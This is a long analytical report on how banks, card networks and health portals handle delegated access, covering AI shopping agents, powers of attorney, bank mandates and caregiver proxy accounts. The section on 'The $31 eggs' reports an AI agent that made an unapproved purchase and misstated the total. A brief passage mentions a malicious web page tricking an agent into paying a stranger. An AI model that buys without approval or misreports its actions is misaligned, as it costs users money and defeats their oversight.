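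A deeper difficulty is that both regulations refer to use or transfers by a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank might say that the consumer gave the card to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation. Or it might say that no other person was involved and that the consumer made the payment with software, as they might with a banking app. Both readings tend to leave the loss with the consumer. When a congressman asked about payments by AI agents in June 2026, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, urged regulators and Congress to consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make, and who counts as the consumer (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

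### Card credentials for AI agents

The card networks have been building credentials that identify an AI agent separately from its user. Most rely on tokens. A token works only in particular circumstances and replaces the card number, so a merchant or a phone doesn't need to hold the real one.

Mastercard's version is the agent token, which links a specific AI agent to a consumer's account and to a record of what the consumer authorized, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The token is the closest equivalent to an authorized user's separate card number. In principle, the bank could cancel it and leave the account holder's own card working, which would solve the problem with notice. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokens for whichever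 card the consumer has chosen, so that the consumer keeps that card's rewards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard also announced a broad partnership with OpenAI in its latest results.

Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives the AI agent its own credential. The bank that issued the card and the merchant's bank can verify this credential cryptographically when deciding whether to approve a payment. The merchant's side can then distinguish a registered agent from an unknown bot, so fraud software is less likely to block a legitimate purchase.

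Visa also has rules for companies that let users pay through AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, another law firm's analysis, explains that such a company must register with Visa, verify the user and the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. In June 2026 Visa announced that ChatGPT could pay with its users' cards. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reports that the feature has spending limits, requires approvals, and lets the agent pay only at approved retailers. The retailer restriction goes further than American Express's cap on a family member, which limits only the amount spent.

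Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the user wanted. It uses "mandates", which are records signed cryptographically so that any alteration can be detected. An Intent Mandate contains the user's instructions to the AI agent, such as a maximum price, a preferred merchant or a requirement for refundability. A Cart Mandate confirms the particular purchase, either because the user approved it or because the agent stayed within the limits already set. Unlike Mastercard's token, which links an agent to an account, the two mandates together link the user's instructions to a specific purchase.

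These systems check limits in different places. For an ordinary authorized user, the issuer enforces the cap when a merchant asks it to approve a purchase. Visa's rules require the company that provides the AI agent to enforce the user's limits, so the company whose software might overspend is also responsible for preventing it. The issuer can verify the agent's credential, which identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the user wanted the item. With AP2, anyone who receives both mandates can compare the basket with the user's instruction. The signatures make the comparison trustworthy, but it can prevent a loss only if someone makes it before the payment goes through.

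In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) identify two further gaps. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system meant to close them, but the problems are real. A valid signature shows that the user once gave permission, but that permission may no longer stand. A limit on total spending can also fail if two requests arrive at the same moment. For example, an AI agent with $10 left might start two $8 purchases at once. If both are checked against the full $10, both succeed and the agent spends $16. The system can prevent this by setting aside the money for the first request when it arrives, before approving either.

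A spending limit does little to stop an AI agent from buying the wrong thing at an acceptable price. For example, an $800 cap would still allow an unsuitable $700 laptop. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television or laptop for a customer who had not stated every requirement. If nothing suited the customer, the correct response was to buy nothing. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, and the best passed 82.2%.

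These systems are still in early use. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by October 2026 and expected that number to double within months. But a month earlier, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, had said that people had adopted AI for shopping but mostly not for paying, according to *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (PYMNTS, 2026). Many purchases by AI agents may therefore still go through ordinary cards saved in shopping accounts.

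### The $31 eggs

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how this went wrong for columnist Geoffrey Fowler in early 2025. He asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search, but did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

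Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart and he left his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43: $13.19 for a dozen eggs, a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. The eggs arrived, but Operator had never asked for approval and had reported the total as $19.68.

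OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and told Fowler that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The only control that worked was the card alert, which came after the money had been spent.

Fowler's best argument against his credit card issuer would be that he had authorised a search, not a purchase. Finding eggs does not require buying them, so implied authority looks doubtful. The CFPB's comment about people who exceed their authority also presupposes that the account holder gave them some authority to buy things, and Fowler arguably gave Operator none. The issuer could reply that he gave Operator access to an account with a saved card, and that Instacart received what appeared to be an ordinary order from a logged-in customer. That might be enough for apparent authority. It could add that he received a dozen eggs, which makes it hard to claim that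 he got no benefit. Fowler would probably lose a claim of unauthorised use, although the issuer might refund him anyway because the amount was small.

Goodwin notes that Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Fowler could have tried this if he had refused the eggs, and if he had succeeded, the merchant would in practice have borne the loss. Goodwin warns merchants to expect such claims from people who simply dislike what their AI agent chose. A large merchant may have a contract that passes the cost on to the agent's provider, but a small grocer is unlikely to have the bargaining power to get one.

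Fowler would probably have been worse off with a debit card. Apparent authority would no longer matter, which helps him, but the bank could argue that he had furnished the access device. He had handed over a shop login rather than the card, and it is unclear whether a login that can charge a saved card counts as a means of access to the bank account. If it does, he bears the full $31.43. Phoning the bank when the alert arrived would have protected him against a second order, but not against the first.

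Goodwin considers liability between users and their banks largely settled, because a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible until the bank is told otherwise. Lande, writing for banks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), treats the question as open. He asks whether a customer whose AI agent buys 260 chicken nuggets with a debit card could call the purchase unauthorised, or could claim that someone fraudulently induced them to trust the agent. Goodwin has the better reading where a user deliberately gives an agent a debit card to shop with. Fowler's case is harder because he gave his agent no permission to shop.

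Suppose Fowler had wanted the eggs and signed an AP2 mandate with a limit of $10. The eggs alone cost $13.19, so any party that compared the basket with the mandate would have refused the payment, and nobody would have lost anything. The $5.99 eggs would also have been refused, because the minimum order brought the bill to at least $20. The AI agent should then have reported that nobody would deliver eggs for $10.

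The effect of a spending limit would also have depended on who checked it. With a $20 limit, Operator would have approved the purchase based on its mistaken total of $19.68, while Instacart charged $31.43. An issuer or merchant that checked the final amount would have seen that it exceeded the limit.

If the payment had gone through despite the $10 limit, the mandate would have become evidence. Issuers usually refund an unauthorised charge first and then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which generally passes it to the merchant unless the merchant can show that the account holder authorised the purchase. A merchant holding a mandate for $10 would struggle to show that the account holder had authorised $31.43. It could not easily rely on apparent authority, because it could see the actual limit. With a debit card, the mandate might help the account holder less, since the exclusion in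 Regulation E has no exception for delegates who ignore written limits. These answers are predictions because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems as of October 2025.

A mandate would have protected the real Fowler only if the shop had required one. He asked for a search, so he would not have signed a permission to buy anything. But Operator was already logged in to an account with a saved card, and the ordinary checkout did not require a mandate. An AI agent working through a logged-in session can still bypass the newer credentials this way.

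The law is least settled on whether the user can recover the money from the company that provides the AI agent. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who spends $150 when told to spend at most $100 can owe the extra $50. Software cannot owe anything, so a claim would have to be against the company. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that matches every stated preference but leaves the passenger only an hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags again. A court would have to decide whether a usable ticket was an unstated condition of the purchase.

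## Powers of attorney and third-party mandates at banks

A power of attorney is a legal document that authorizes one person, the attorney, to act for another. The attorney need not be a lawyer and is usually a relative. Card issuers create authorized users under their own contracts, but a power of attorney exists before any bank has seen it. One document can cover a person's house, taxes and accounts at several banks, but the attorney has to register it with each bank separately. Each bank then decides which of its branches, phone lines and websites the attorney can use.

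### What an attorney can do

Clydesdale Bank tells its UK customers that a general power of attorney does not limit what the attorney can do for them unless they write limits into it. An account holder can also appoint several attorneys and either require them to act together or let each act alone.

An account holder might set a written limit of £1,000 a month on an attorney's withdrawals. *If I needed someone* (Lees, 2025), a study for the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute in Britain, found that online banking and card systems often cannot enforce a limit this detailed, so the attorney can act only in a branch. An account holder who sets such a limit may therefore get a less convenient service than one who gives the attorney full authority.

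Nearly 40 US states have enacted some form of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), according to the National Notary Association's *MI House Bill 4644*. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), which drafts model laws for states to adopt, wrote the Act. The Act calls the attorney an "agent" and requires the agent to be a person, which includes a company but not software.

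Under the Act, the attorney gets some powers only if the document grants them expressly, including making gifts, changing who will receive an account when its holder dies, and delegating their authority to someone else. Authority to do "everything I could do myself" does not cover these powers, because an attorney could use them to use up the account holder's property or upset the holder's plans for it after death. For example, a daughter with a general power could pay her father's care home but could not give $10,000 of his money to her brother.

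The attorney must normally keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions. If the account holder, a court or a protective agency asks for the record, the attorney has 30 days to produce it or explain the delay. Relatives and caregivers can ask a court to review the attorney's conduct, and an attorney who breaks the rules must repay any resulting loss. Because the attorney, as delegate, keeps the audit log, the bank's own records are a useful check on it, but only if they show whether the attorney or the account holder made each transaction.

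### Loss of capacity, and how a power ends

An account holder must have mental capacity when they sign a power of attorney, meaning they can understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate it. In England and Wales, an ordinary power lapses if they later lose capacity. It suits someone going into hospital for a month, but not someone with dementia, because it would end when they needed it.

A lasting power of attorney remains valid after the account holder loses mental capacity. The account holder has to set it up in advance and register it with the Office of the Public Guardian, a government body. Registration cost £82 in 2025, with a rise to £92 due that November, and professional fees can add hundreds of pounds. If the account holder did not arrange one in time, relatives must apply to the Court of Protection for authority to manage the person's money.

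The American Act makes every power "durable", meaning it survives loss of capacity, unless the document says otherwise. An earlier model law had the opposite default. NCCUSL changed it because it assumed that most people want to avoid needing a court-appointed guardian.

A power of attorney ends when the account holder dies or revokes it, when its purpose is complete, or on a date set in the document. It also ends if the attorney dies, resigns or loses capacity and the document names no replacement. If the attorney is the account holder's spouse, filing for divorce normally ends their authority. But a power does not expire just because it is old, and signing a new one does not cancel an old one unless the new document states that it does. Someone who appoints their daughter this year may have forgotten that a nephew still holds a power from 2010.

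Revocation is also weaker under the Act than under the card rules. A bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith can rely on it until the employee handling the transaction actually knows that the power has ended. If a woman writes to her bank's head office to revoke her nephew's power, and the next day a cashier who has not heard about it pays him $2,000, the Act protects the bank and she would have to recover the money from the nephew. A debit card withdrawal could turn out differently, because other banking laws override the Act and her letter would count as notice under Regulation E.

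### Third-party mandates

A third-party mandate is an instruction to one bank to let a named person operate an account within stated limits. Clydesdale Bank lets the account holder choose what the delegate can see and do, and requires a separate mandate for each account. The delegate must be at least 18 and cannot arrange an overdraft or open or close an account. Both people sign the mandate at a branch. The mandate lapses if the account holder loses mental capacity, so the bank advises against one for anyone who expects to lose capacity.

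A bank can enforce a mandate more easily than a power of attorney. The bank writes the mandate's options, so it can leave out any that its systems cannot apply, whereas a solicitor drafting a power of attorney may not know what those systems can do.

However, the options vary a good deal between providers. Lees checked the websites of 18 UK banks and building societies and found that 13 offered mandates. Only some of the 13 let the delegate change regular payments, and few provided a card.

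### Attorneys who could not get online

Decided complaints show how little a valid power of attorney can do for someone who wants to use a bank's website or app.

The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank should not treat an attorney differently from the customer* (2026) describes a complaint from New Zealand. Andrew held an enduring power of attorney for his mother, Marjorie, who was in care and had trouble getting about. The bank let him see her everyday accounts through internet banking, but not her credit card account. It also refused to let him set a PIN for her replacement card when she couldn't get to a branch.

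Andrew argued that the law let him do anything for his mother that she could lawfully do herself. The bank replied that the law gave him authority but did not oblige anyone else to accept his instructions, and that its terms allowed it to refuse. It offered to add him to the account as a card holder, which would have let him see the transactions but also given him a card to spend with. He had asked only to see the account and set a PIN for his mother's card.

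The ombudsman agreed that the bank did not have to accept every instruction from an attorney, just as it did not have to with a customer, but said it should not deny an attorney a service without a good reason. The bank had explained its position on the PIN, but it still needed a sound reason for hiding the account online when Andrew could get the same information by phone, on paper or in a branch. Andrew then withdrew the complaint, so the case established only that the bank owed him a reason.

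British ombudsmen have been more willing to accept the bank's explanation. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5146386*, a 2025 decision, concerned L, the attorney for Mrs G, a Lloyds customer with advanced dementia. L had registered her lasting power of attorney with the bank in April 2022 but managed the money through Mrs G's mobile app. In 2024 Mrs G's home was sold, and L began moving the proceeds into savings accounts. Lloyds flagged the transfers as out of character for Mrs G, discovered that L was making them and restricted the app. It would restore access only if Mrs G answered security questions, which she could no longer do.

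Lloyds told L to register for online banking under her own name and use its desktop website, because its app did not support attorneys. She eventually got the site to work in her phone's browser, but found it clumsier than the app and missed its transaction alerts. Lloyds said it hoped to let attorneys use the app with their own credentials one day, but that this would take significant development, far more than issuing compatible usernames and passwords.

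L also argued that, since Lloyds knew about the power of attorney, it would know that L was responsible for anything done through Mrs G's login. This is the usual defence of credential sharing, and it is weak because the bank would have to assume that L was behind every login, including one by a thief or another relative. The ombudsman did not uphold the complaint, because Lloyds had never permitted L to use Mrs G's app, it had given L another way to access the account, and whether to build app access for attorneys was a commercial decision.

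The son in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6249360* (2026) fared worse. He had used his mother's Lloyds login for three years before the bank stopped him in November 2025. He held a lasting power of attorney but had not registered it with the bank, and registering it would not have given him online access because he lived abroad. Lloyds said its systems could not give online access to non-customers living outside the UK, and offered telephone banking instead. The ombudsman found it difficult to see what risk the bank was worried about, but again treated the matter as a commercial decision and did not uphold the complaint.

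When a son registered a power of attorney at Leeds Building Society to help his father, the father lost the ability to make payments online, and the son could not make them either. They could view the balance online, but had to do everything else by phone, by post or in a branch. Leeds said its computers could not support "dual profile access", meaning separate access for two people. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6267089* (2026), the ombudsman sympathised with the son's view that this defeated the purpose of the power, but did not uphold the complaint. Leeds had published the restriction and offered other channels.

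The Lloyds and Leeds decisions do not prove that the banks acted lawfully. Ombudsmen decide what is fair in each case, and the one who heard L's complaint left any question of unlawful discrimination to the courts. Ombudsmen also cannot order a bank to change its systems. In both Lloyds cases, they could not compensate the attorney for the inconvenience because only the account holder counted as the bank's customer.

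### What the regulator found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates UK banks. Under its Consumer Duty, a firm must give a person whom the customer or the law has authorised the same level of support as it would give the customer. In L's case, the ombudsman read this as requiring an appropriate standard of help without unreasonable barriers, but not support through L's preferred channel.

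The FCA also sent information requests to seven banks and building societies to examine how they treat attorneys in practice, according to its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. It published its findings on this part of the work in April 2025. Most of the firms offered attorneys a limited range of channels, often without online or app banking. This often appeared to result from the firms' investment decisions, and the FCA suggested that they could expand access by committing resources to it. That casts some doubt on explanations like the one from Leeds. Its system may well be unable to handle two people, but a firm can choose to replace or extend its system.

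Some attorneys and customers went for long periods without access to money for essential bills. Others had to repeat themselves to different staff or found that the bank had lost their case. The FCA also found good practice. One firm had a dedicated phone line for powers of attorney, and others had forums where staff could find individual solutions to complex cases. The FCA wrote to all the firms about its findings and the next steps it expected.

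Solicitors advise families not to assume they will get online access. Wedlake Bell's *Banks and powers of attorney* (2025) recommends booking an appointment, because some branches don't have someone who can process a power of attorney every day, and checking beforehand whether the bank wants the original, a certified copy or an official access code. The family should then ask separately about access by branch, phone, website and app, and ask who will get a debit card.

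### Carers' cards and other narrower tools

Lees drew on two surveys from February 2025, one of 158 people with mental health problems and one of 36 people who had supported someone with such problems. All the respondents belonged to the institute's panel, whose members may be more engaged than the general public. He also held a focus group with eight of the respondents, consulted experts from banks and consumer groups, and analysed the FCA's nationally representative Financial Lives survey from 2022. Nationwide Building Society sponsored the study.

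In the national survey, 4% of people had handled someone else's money under a power of attorney and 1% under a third-party mandate, while 8% had done so through a joint account. Of those who had acted for someone through an authorised route, 39% reported a bad experience. Poorly trained staff were the most common problem (19%), followed by difficulty or delay in registering the authority (16%) and poor customer service (15%).

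Panel members said they avoided the official routes mainly because setting them up was too hard, especially for someone already unwell, and because a power of attorney seemed to give away too much control. Many shared their card or login instead. Some banks' official routes are much better. At one UK bank, a carer registered a power of attorney entirely online, could then see the other person's accounts in the carer's own banking app, and was offered a debit card in the carer's own name. This is much of what L wanted from Lloyds.

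Lees wants banks to offer narrower tools alongside powers of attorney:

- A carers' card is a debit card for a trusted person. It draws either on the main account, up to a limit for a set period, or on a separate balance that the account holder tops up. The account holder can cancel it at any time.
- Notifications tell the trusted person about activity on the account without letting them spend anything.
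- Payment controls let the trusted person make or block certain payments, such as gambling or anything above a chosen amount.

Of 18 banks and building societies checked, seven offered a carers' card, three offered notifications and one gave a trusted person partial control of the account. Some may offer help they do not advertise. NatWest's group introduced carers' cards during the pandemic and withdrew them once restrictions ended, so a large bank can evidently introduce such a card quickly if it chooses to.

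Demand was strongest for help with individual tasks. Among panel members who had given or considered giving someone access, 79% were interested in having a trusted person speak to the bank for them in specific situations, and 72% in having that person make one-off payments. About half were interested in a separate card. Only 71 people answered this question, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

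A carers' card with its own balance limits what the account holder can lose, unlike the American Express cap. If someone loads £60 for the week's shopping, the delegate should not be able to spend more than £60. A card like this would suit an AI agent that buys groceries. Notifications would have let Andrew follow his mother's credit card spending without a card of his own.

Lees proposes that banks and the government agree on a minimum set of these tools, as they once did for basic bank accounts. He points to gambling blocks, which only three banks offered in 2018 and around 18 banks and building societies offer now.

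### The American duty to accept the document

American banks have also turned away people acting under a power of attorney. In a survey that informed the Uniform Act, answered mostly by lawyers who work on wills and elder law, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty.

NCCUSL responded with two rules for "acknowledged" powers of attorney, those whose signature a notary or similar official appears to have verified. A bank that accepts such a power in good faith doesn't have to investigate the attorney, and it is protected even if the signature turns out to be forged or the attorney exceeds their authority. In return, the bank may refuse such a power only on certain grounds.

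Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* gives a bank seven business days to accept the power or ask for more, such as a lawyer's opinion or the attorney-in-fact's certification of the facts under penalty of perjury. Once the bank receives what it asked for, it has five business days to accept. It cannot insist on its own form. If it refuses wrongly, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal costs.

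The bank can still refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the request. It can also refuse if it has reported, or knows that someone else has reported, a good-faith belief that the attorney may be abusing or exploiting the account holder. It does not have to do anything for an attorney that it would not have to do for the account holder in the same circumstances.

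The strength of this duty varies by state. West Virginia Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged statutory form power of attorney* applies it only to military powers of attorney and to documents that substantially follow the state's own form. Delaware Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged personal power of attorney* makes a bank that wrongly refuses liable for damages as well as legal costs. This is a stronger deterrent, since a bank might otherwise risk little by waiting to see whether the attorney sues.

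The duty would probably not have helped L, because Lloyds had accepted her power of attorney in 2022 and the dispute was about an app. The Act's rule on refusals does not mention apps or websites, so an American bank that serves attorneys only in branches may well comply with it.

### What a similar law for AI agents would need

A legislature could extend the same arrangement to AI agents by protecting banks that accept an agent's authority and penalizing those that refuse without good reason. It would first need a substitute for the notary, who confirms that the account holder really signed. A cryptographic signature like those in Google's AP2 mandates could do this if the law presumed it genuine, but someone would have to verify the account holder before they first used it. A click in a logged-in browser would not be enough, because the AI agent might have made it.

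An American bank can also ask an attorney to certify under penalty of perjury that a power is still in force. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent for perjury, so a person or the company that runs the agent would have to certify instead. The Act allows a company to be an attorney, so an account holder could in principle appoint the provider, which would then have to act in good faith and keep records. Few providers are likely to want that role, and any that accepted it would probably ask the account holder to waive its liability. The Act allows such a waiver except where an attorney acts dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference.

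The protection for banks would be harder to apply fairly to AI agents. The Act puts the risk of a defective power of attorney on the account holder, who at least chose the attorney and can sue them. If a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into paying a stranger, the same rule could leave the account holder with the loss and a doubtful claim against the agent's provider. A legislature that protected banks this way should probably make the provider liable for such losses.

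The rule about what a bank knows would also need rewriting, because it depends on the employee who handles the transaction, and no employee handles a payment that an AI agent sends overnight. A workable version would treat the bank as knowing about a revocation as soon as its systems received it. The time limits fit better. Seven business days is too slow for a bill due tonight, but a user could register the agent once, in advance, much as an attorney does.

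The mandate is a better model for scope than the power of attorney. The Act has standard definitions of subjects such as banking and taxes, so a short phrase means the same to every bank, but general authority over "banks and other financial institutions" would be far too broad for most AI agents. A standard list of permissions could instead include viewing balances and paying existing bills up to a set amount, with overdrafts and new accounts always excluded. Each bank would have to be able to enforce every item, or a careful user would have the same problem as the account holder with the £1,000 limit.

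Designers of AI agents may not have considered what should happen when a user loses mental capacity. An agent that pays someone's bills will keep paying them after the user develops dementia, which may be helpful. But a third-party mandate would have lapsed by then, and the user can no longer check the agent's work. The bank could ask the user from time to time whether the permission should continue. Lees asked panel members how often they would want such a check on a human delegate: 30% chose every time the delegate needed access, 16% monthly, 21% annually and 13% never.

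A human attorney might also use an AI agent to keep up with a parent's bills. The Act allows re-delegation only with express permission, but this rule concerns delegation to another person, so giving the work to software may count as merely using a tool. Even then, the attorney could still be liable for the agent's mistakes, because the protection for attorneys who carefully choose and monitor a human helper does not mention software. The attorney would probably also break the bank's rules by sharing their own login with the agent, as L did by using Mrs G's.

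The law would also have to require banks to give the agent its own login. Leeds accepted the father's power of attorney but had no separate profile to give his son, and the ombudsman counted phone, post and branch services as reasonable alternatives. They would be poor alternatives for an AI agent built to work online. If a bank had to recognise the agent's authority but did not have to give it a login, the user would probably go back to sharing their own.

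## Caregivers: proxy accounts for health records, and password sharing

A patient portal is a website or app where patients can read test results, book appointments and write to their clinicians. When a patient is old or ill, a relative often does some of this for them. Many US hospitals offer a proxy account, which gives the caregiver their own login to the patient's record. Even so, many caregivers log in with the patient's password, and several studies have tried to find out how many and why.

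### How a proxy account works

Cleveland Clinic's *MyChart Record Sharing* explains how an adult patient adds a proxy in MyChart, a portal from the software company Epic. The patient sends an email invitation from the portal's sharing menu. The caregiver follows the link, logs in to their own MyChart account and enters the patient's date of birth. Three wrong dates block the request. The caregiver doesn't have to be a Cleveland Clinic patient.

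Spouses and people with a power of attorney need proxy access too. Someone with a power of attorney has to send a paper form with copies of the legal documents. The form typically takes one to two weeks to process, while an electronic request usually takes three business days or less.

The caregiver can then switch between their own record and the patient's. According to the help page for MyChart, the name of the account appears at the top of the screen, which should stop a daughter from booking her own blood test in her mother's name. Each health organisation decides what proxies can see and do. MyMichigan's *Adults Granting MyChart Proxy Access to Other Adults* lists four levels:

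| Level | Health record | Appointments and messages | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Yes | Yes | No |
| View only | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduling and messaging only | No | Yes | No |
| Billing only | No | No | Yes |

These levels are narrower than anything Gmail offers, but access to one can reveal information that belongs to another. MyMichigan warns that appointments, messages and bills may contain clinical details. A neighbour with billing access could learn from an invoice that the patient has been seeing a psychiatrist.

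Adult patients often can't hide individual items from a proxy. URMC, a medical centre in Rochester, New York, reminds patients that a proxy can see all their information, including past messages with clinicians. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *MyChart for Parents and Caregivers*, parents cannot see anything in a teenager's record that the care team has marked confidential. The software can therefore hide particular items, but in this case clinicians choose which ones. For adults, Johns Hopkins offers a choice between full access and scheduling only.

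*Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* (Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues, 2022) argues that patients should have finer control over what caregivers can see and do. One patient may want a caregiver to request prescriptions without reading the doctor's notes, while another may want the caregiver to read the notes because the patient can't remember what the doctor said.

A Cleveland Clinic patient can check who has opened their record and when, under "Who's Accessed My Record". To remove a proxy, the patient selects the person's name and clicks "Revoke Access". The caregiver receives an automatic message about when access ends, so a patient can't remove a controlling relative without the relative knowing. At Johns Hopkins, the proxy can also end the arrangement. At Cleveland Clinic, a parent's access to a child's record expires on the child's 18th birthday.

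Misuse of proxy access usually harms the patient's privacy, and revoking access cannot undo that harm. MyMichigan warns that a proxy may already have copied or shared the patient's information. It adds that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover proxies, so it may no longer protect information they disclose.

MyChart also has a much narrower tool, Share Everywhere, for showing a record to someone like a chiropractor or a school nurse. The patient generates a single-use code that expires after five minutes. The recipient enters it with the patient's date of birth, sees a summary of the record and loses access on logging out. This is close to the single-task access Alcorn wanted for his AI agent, but an agent would have trouble using it because the page for entering the code has a reCAPTCHA, a test designed to keep software out.

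### What hospital staff advised

A 2020 study led by Celine Latulipe, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, tested what hospitals tell caregivers who ask for access. Her team called 102 US hospitals, posing as the children of older patients. In each state and the District of Columbia, they called one independent hospital and one that belonged to a larger health system.

Physician's Weekly reports that 69 of the 102 hospitals (68%) offered proxy accounts to caregivers of adults, 26 did not, and staff at the other seven didn't know. Hospitals in larger systems were more likely to offer them than independent ones (80% versus 55%). Of the 69, only 28 let people set up the account from home, while 20 required the patient to come in and 21 required both patient and caregiver to come in. A housebound patient therefore could not have set up a proxy account by the ordinary route at 41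 of these hospitals.

The callers also asked staff at 94 hospitals about using the patient's password. Staff at 42 hospitals (45%) advised it, those at 29 discouraged it, and those at 23 would not say either way. Staff recommended sharing more often at hospitals without proxy accounts (19 of 25, or 76%) than at hospitals with them (23 of 69, or 33%).

That difference suggests that offering a proxy account reduces password sharing, but it doesn't prove it, because hospitals that offer the accounts may also train their staff better. Independent hospitals were more likely to permit sharing even after the researchers adjusted for whether they offered proxy accounts, so something else about them must also matter. The study also measured what one employee told a caller, which may differ from official policy and from what caregivers do.

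Still, at a third of the hospitals that offered proxy accounts, an employee reached by phone recommended sharing the patient's password instead. Latulipe told Reuters, in a report carried by The Rheumatologist, that these employees were probably telling people to break the portal's terms of service. Her team also found that only 13 of the 69 hospitals let patients restrict the types of information a proxy could see. At the others, a proxy account would have done little to help a patient keep something from a caregiver, although it would still have given them separate logins and a way to remove the caregiver's access.

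### Why the figures for caregiver access differ so much

Many people open the online health records of someone they care for, but few adult patients' portal accounts have a registered caregiver. *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025), a US government data brief, reports that 51% of people had opened the online record of someone they cared for in the past year, up from 24% in 2020. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. Six of them counted proxy registrations for adult patients, and all six found a registered caregiver on fewer than 3% of portal accounts.

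These figures are consistent. The federal survey asks whether someone opened the other person's record, but not whose login they used, so the 51% includes people who used the other person's login, such as a son who types his father's password. The six studies counted only caregivers with their own login.

The percentages also describe different groups. Richwine refers to the share of "individuals", but the 51% appears to be a share of caregivers. In *Digital Health Engagement Behaviors in US Family Caregivers*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) analysed earlier rounds of the same survey and found that 44.5% of unpaid caregivers had opened the record of the person they cared for in 2022, close to Richwine's 46% for that year. The six studies instead calculated shares of all the portal accounts they examined, many of which belong to people who need no help.

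Suppose a clinic has 1,000 adult patients with portal accounts, and 100 of them have a caregiver. Fifty of the caregivers look at the patient's record, 25 through a proxy account and 25 with the patient's password. A survey of caregivers would find that 50% have access, while the clinic's own records would show registered proxies on 2.5% of accounts.

Two smaller differences widen the gap. About 39% of the caregivers in Lee and colleagues' sample were looking after a child, and proxy access is often routine for parents. The review's six studies also date from 2022 or earlier, and registration may have risen since.

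Studies of portal messages show more clearly whose login caregivers use. In three studies in the 2022 review, messages from caregivers' own logins made up less than 3% of the messages about adult patients. Two other studies, one of people with diabetes and one of people aged 85 or over, found that caregivers wrote between 20% and 60% of the messages sent from patients' logins.

Wolff and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,000 portal messages in which caregivers writing from the patient's login identified themselves only about half the time. In the other half, a doctor could mistake a daughter's impression of the symptoms for the patient's own. Wolff and colleagues point out that staff also can't tell who answered a health questionnaire or uploaded a legal document, such as end-of-life care instructions.

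### A campaign that barely changed registration

If caregivers share passwords because they haven't heard of proxy accounts, publicity should help. *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals* (Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues, 2025) tested this at three US health organisations with 16,005 patients aged 65 or over. The clinics promoted proxy accounts for a year through brochures, posters, appointment reminders and conversations with staff.

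The rate of new caregiver registrations hardly changed. Among patients with no registered caregiver, 0.7% added one in the six months before the campaign, 1.3% during the twelve-month campaign, and 0.6% in the six months after it. Caregivers who were already registered logged in somewhat more often afterwards.

Overall, 10.3% of the patients had a registered caregiver, well above the figures in the earlier review. The rate was 24.6% at a geriatric service and 5.0% at ordinary primary care clinics, which suggests that families are more likely to register when the patient needs a lot of help.

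The campaign may have failed because few people noticed it. Only 43% of the patients who answered a survey at the end knew that proxy accounts existed, and about 7% of all respondents remembered receiving written material about them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what well-informed families would choose. Gleason and colleagues also blame the registration process, which can be cumbersome. Of the 91 caregivers who answered, 53% used the patient's login, 34% used their own and 13% used both. Only 15% of the people invited responded, so these percentages are rough.

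In *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten patients in their sixties and early seventies from a clinic that served mainly people on low incomes. Four had let a caregiver into their patient portal, all by sharing their password. The medical centre offered proxy accounts, but patients had to fill in paper forms to get one.

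One woman chose an easy-to-remember password and gave it to her daughter, who mostly used it to check appointments. Another shared hers with several of her children and a home health assistant. A man's brother could also log in, but had not done so as far as the man knew.

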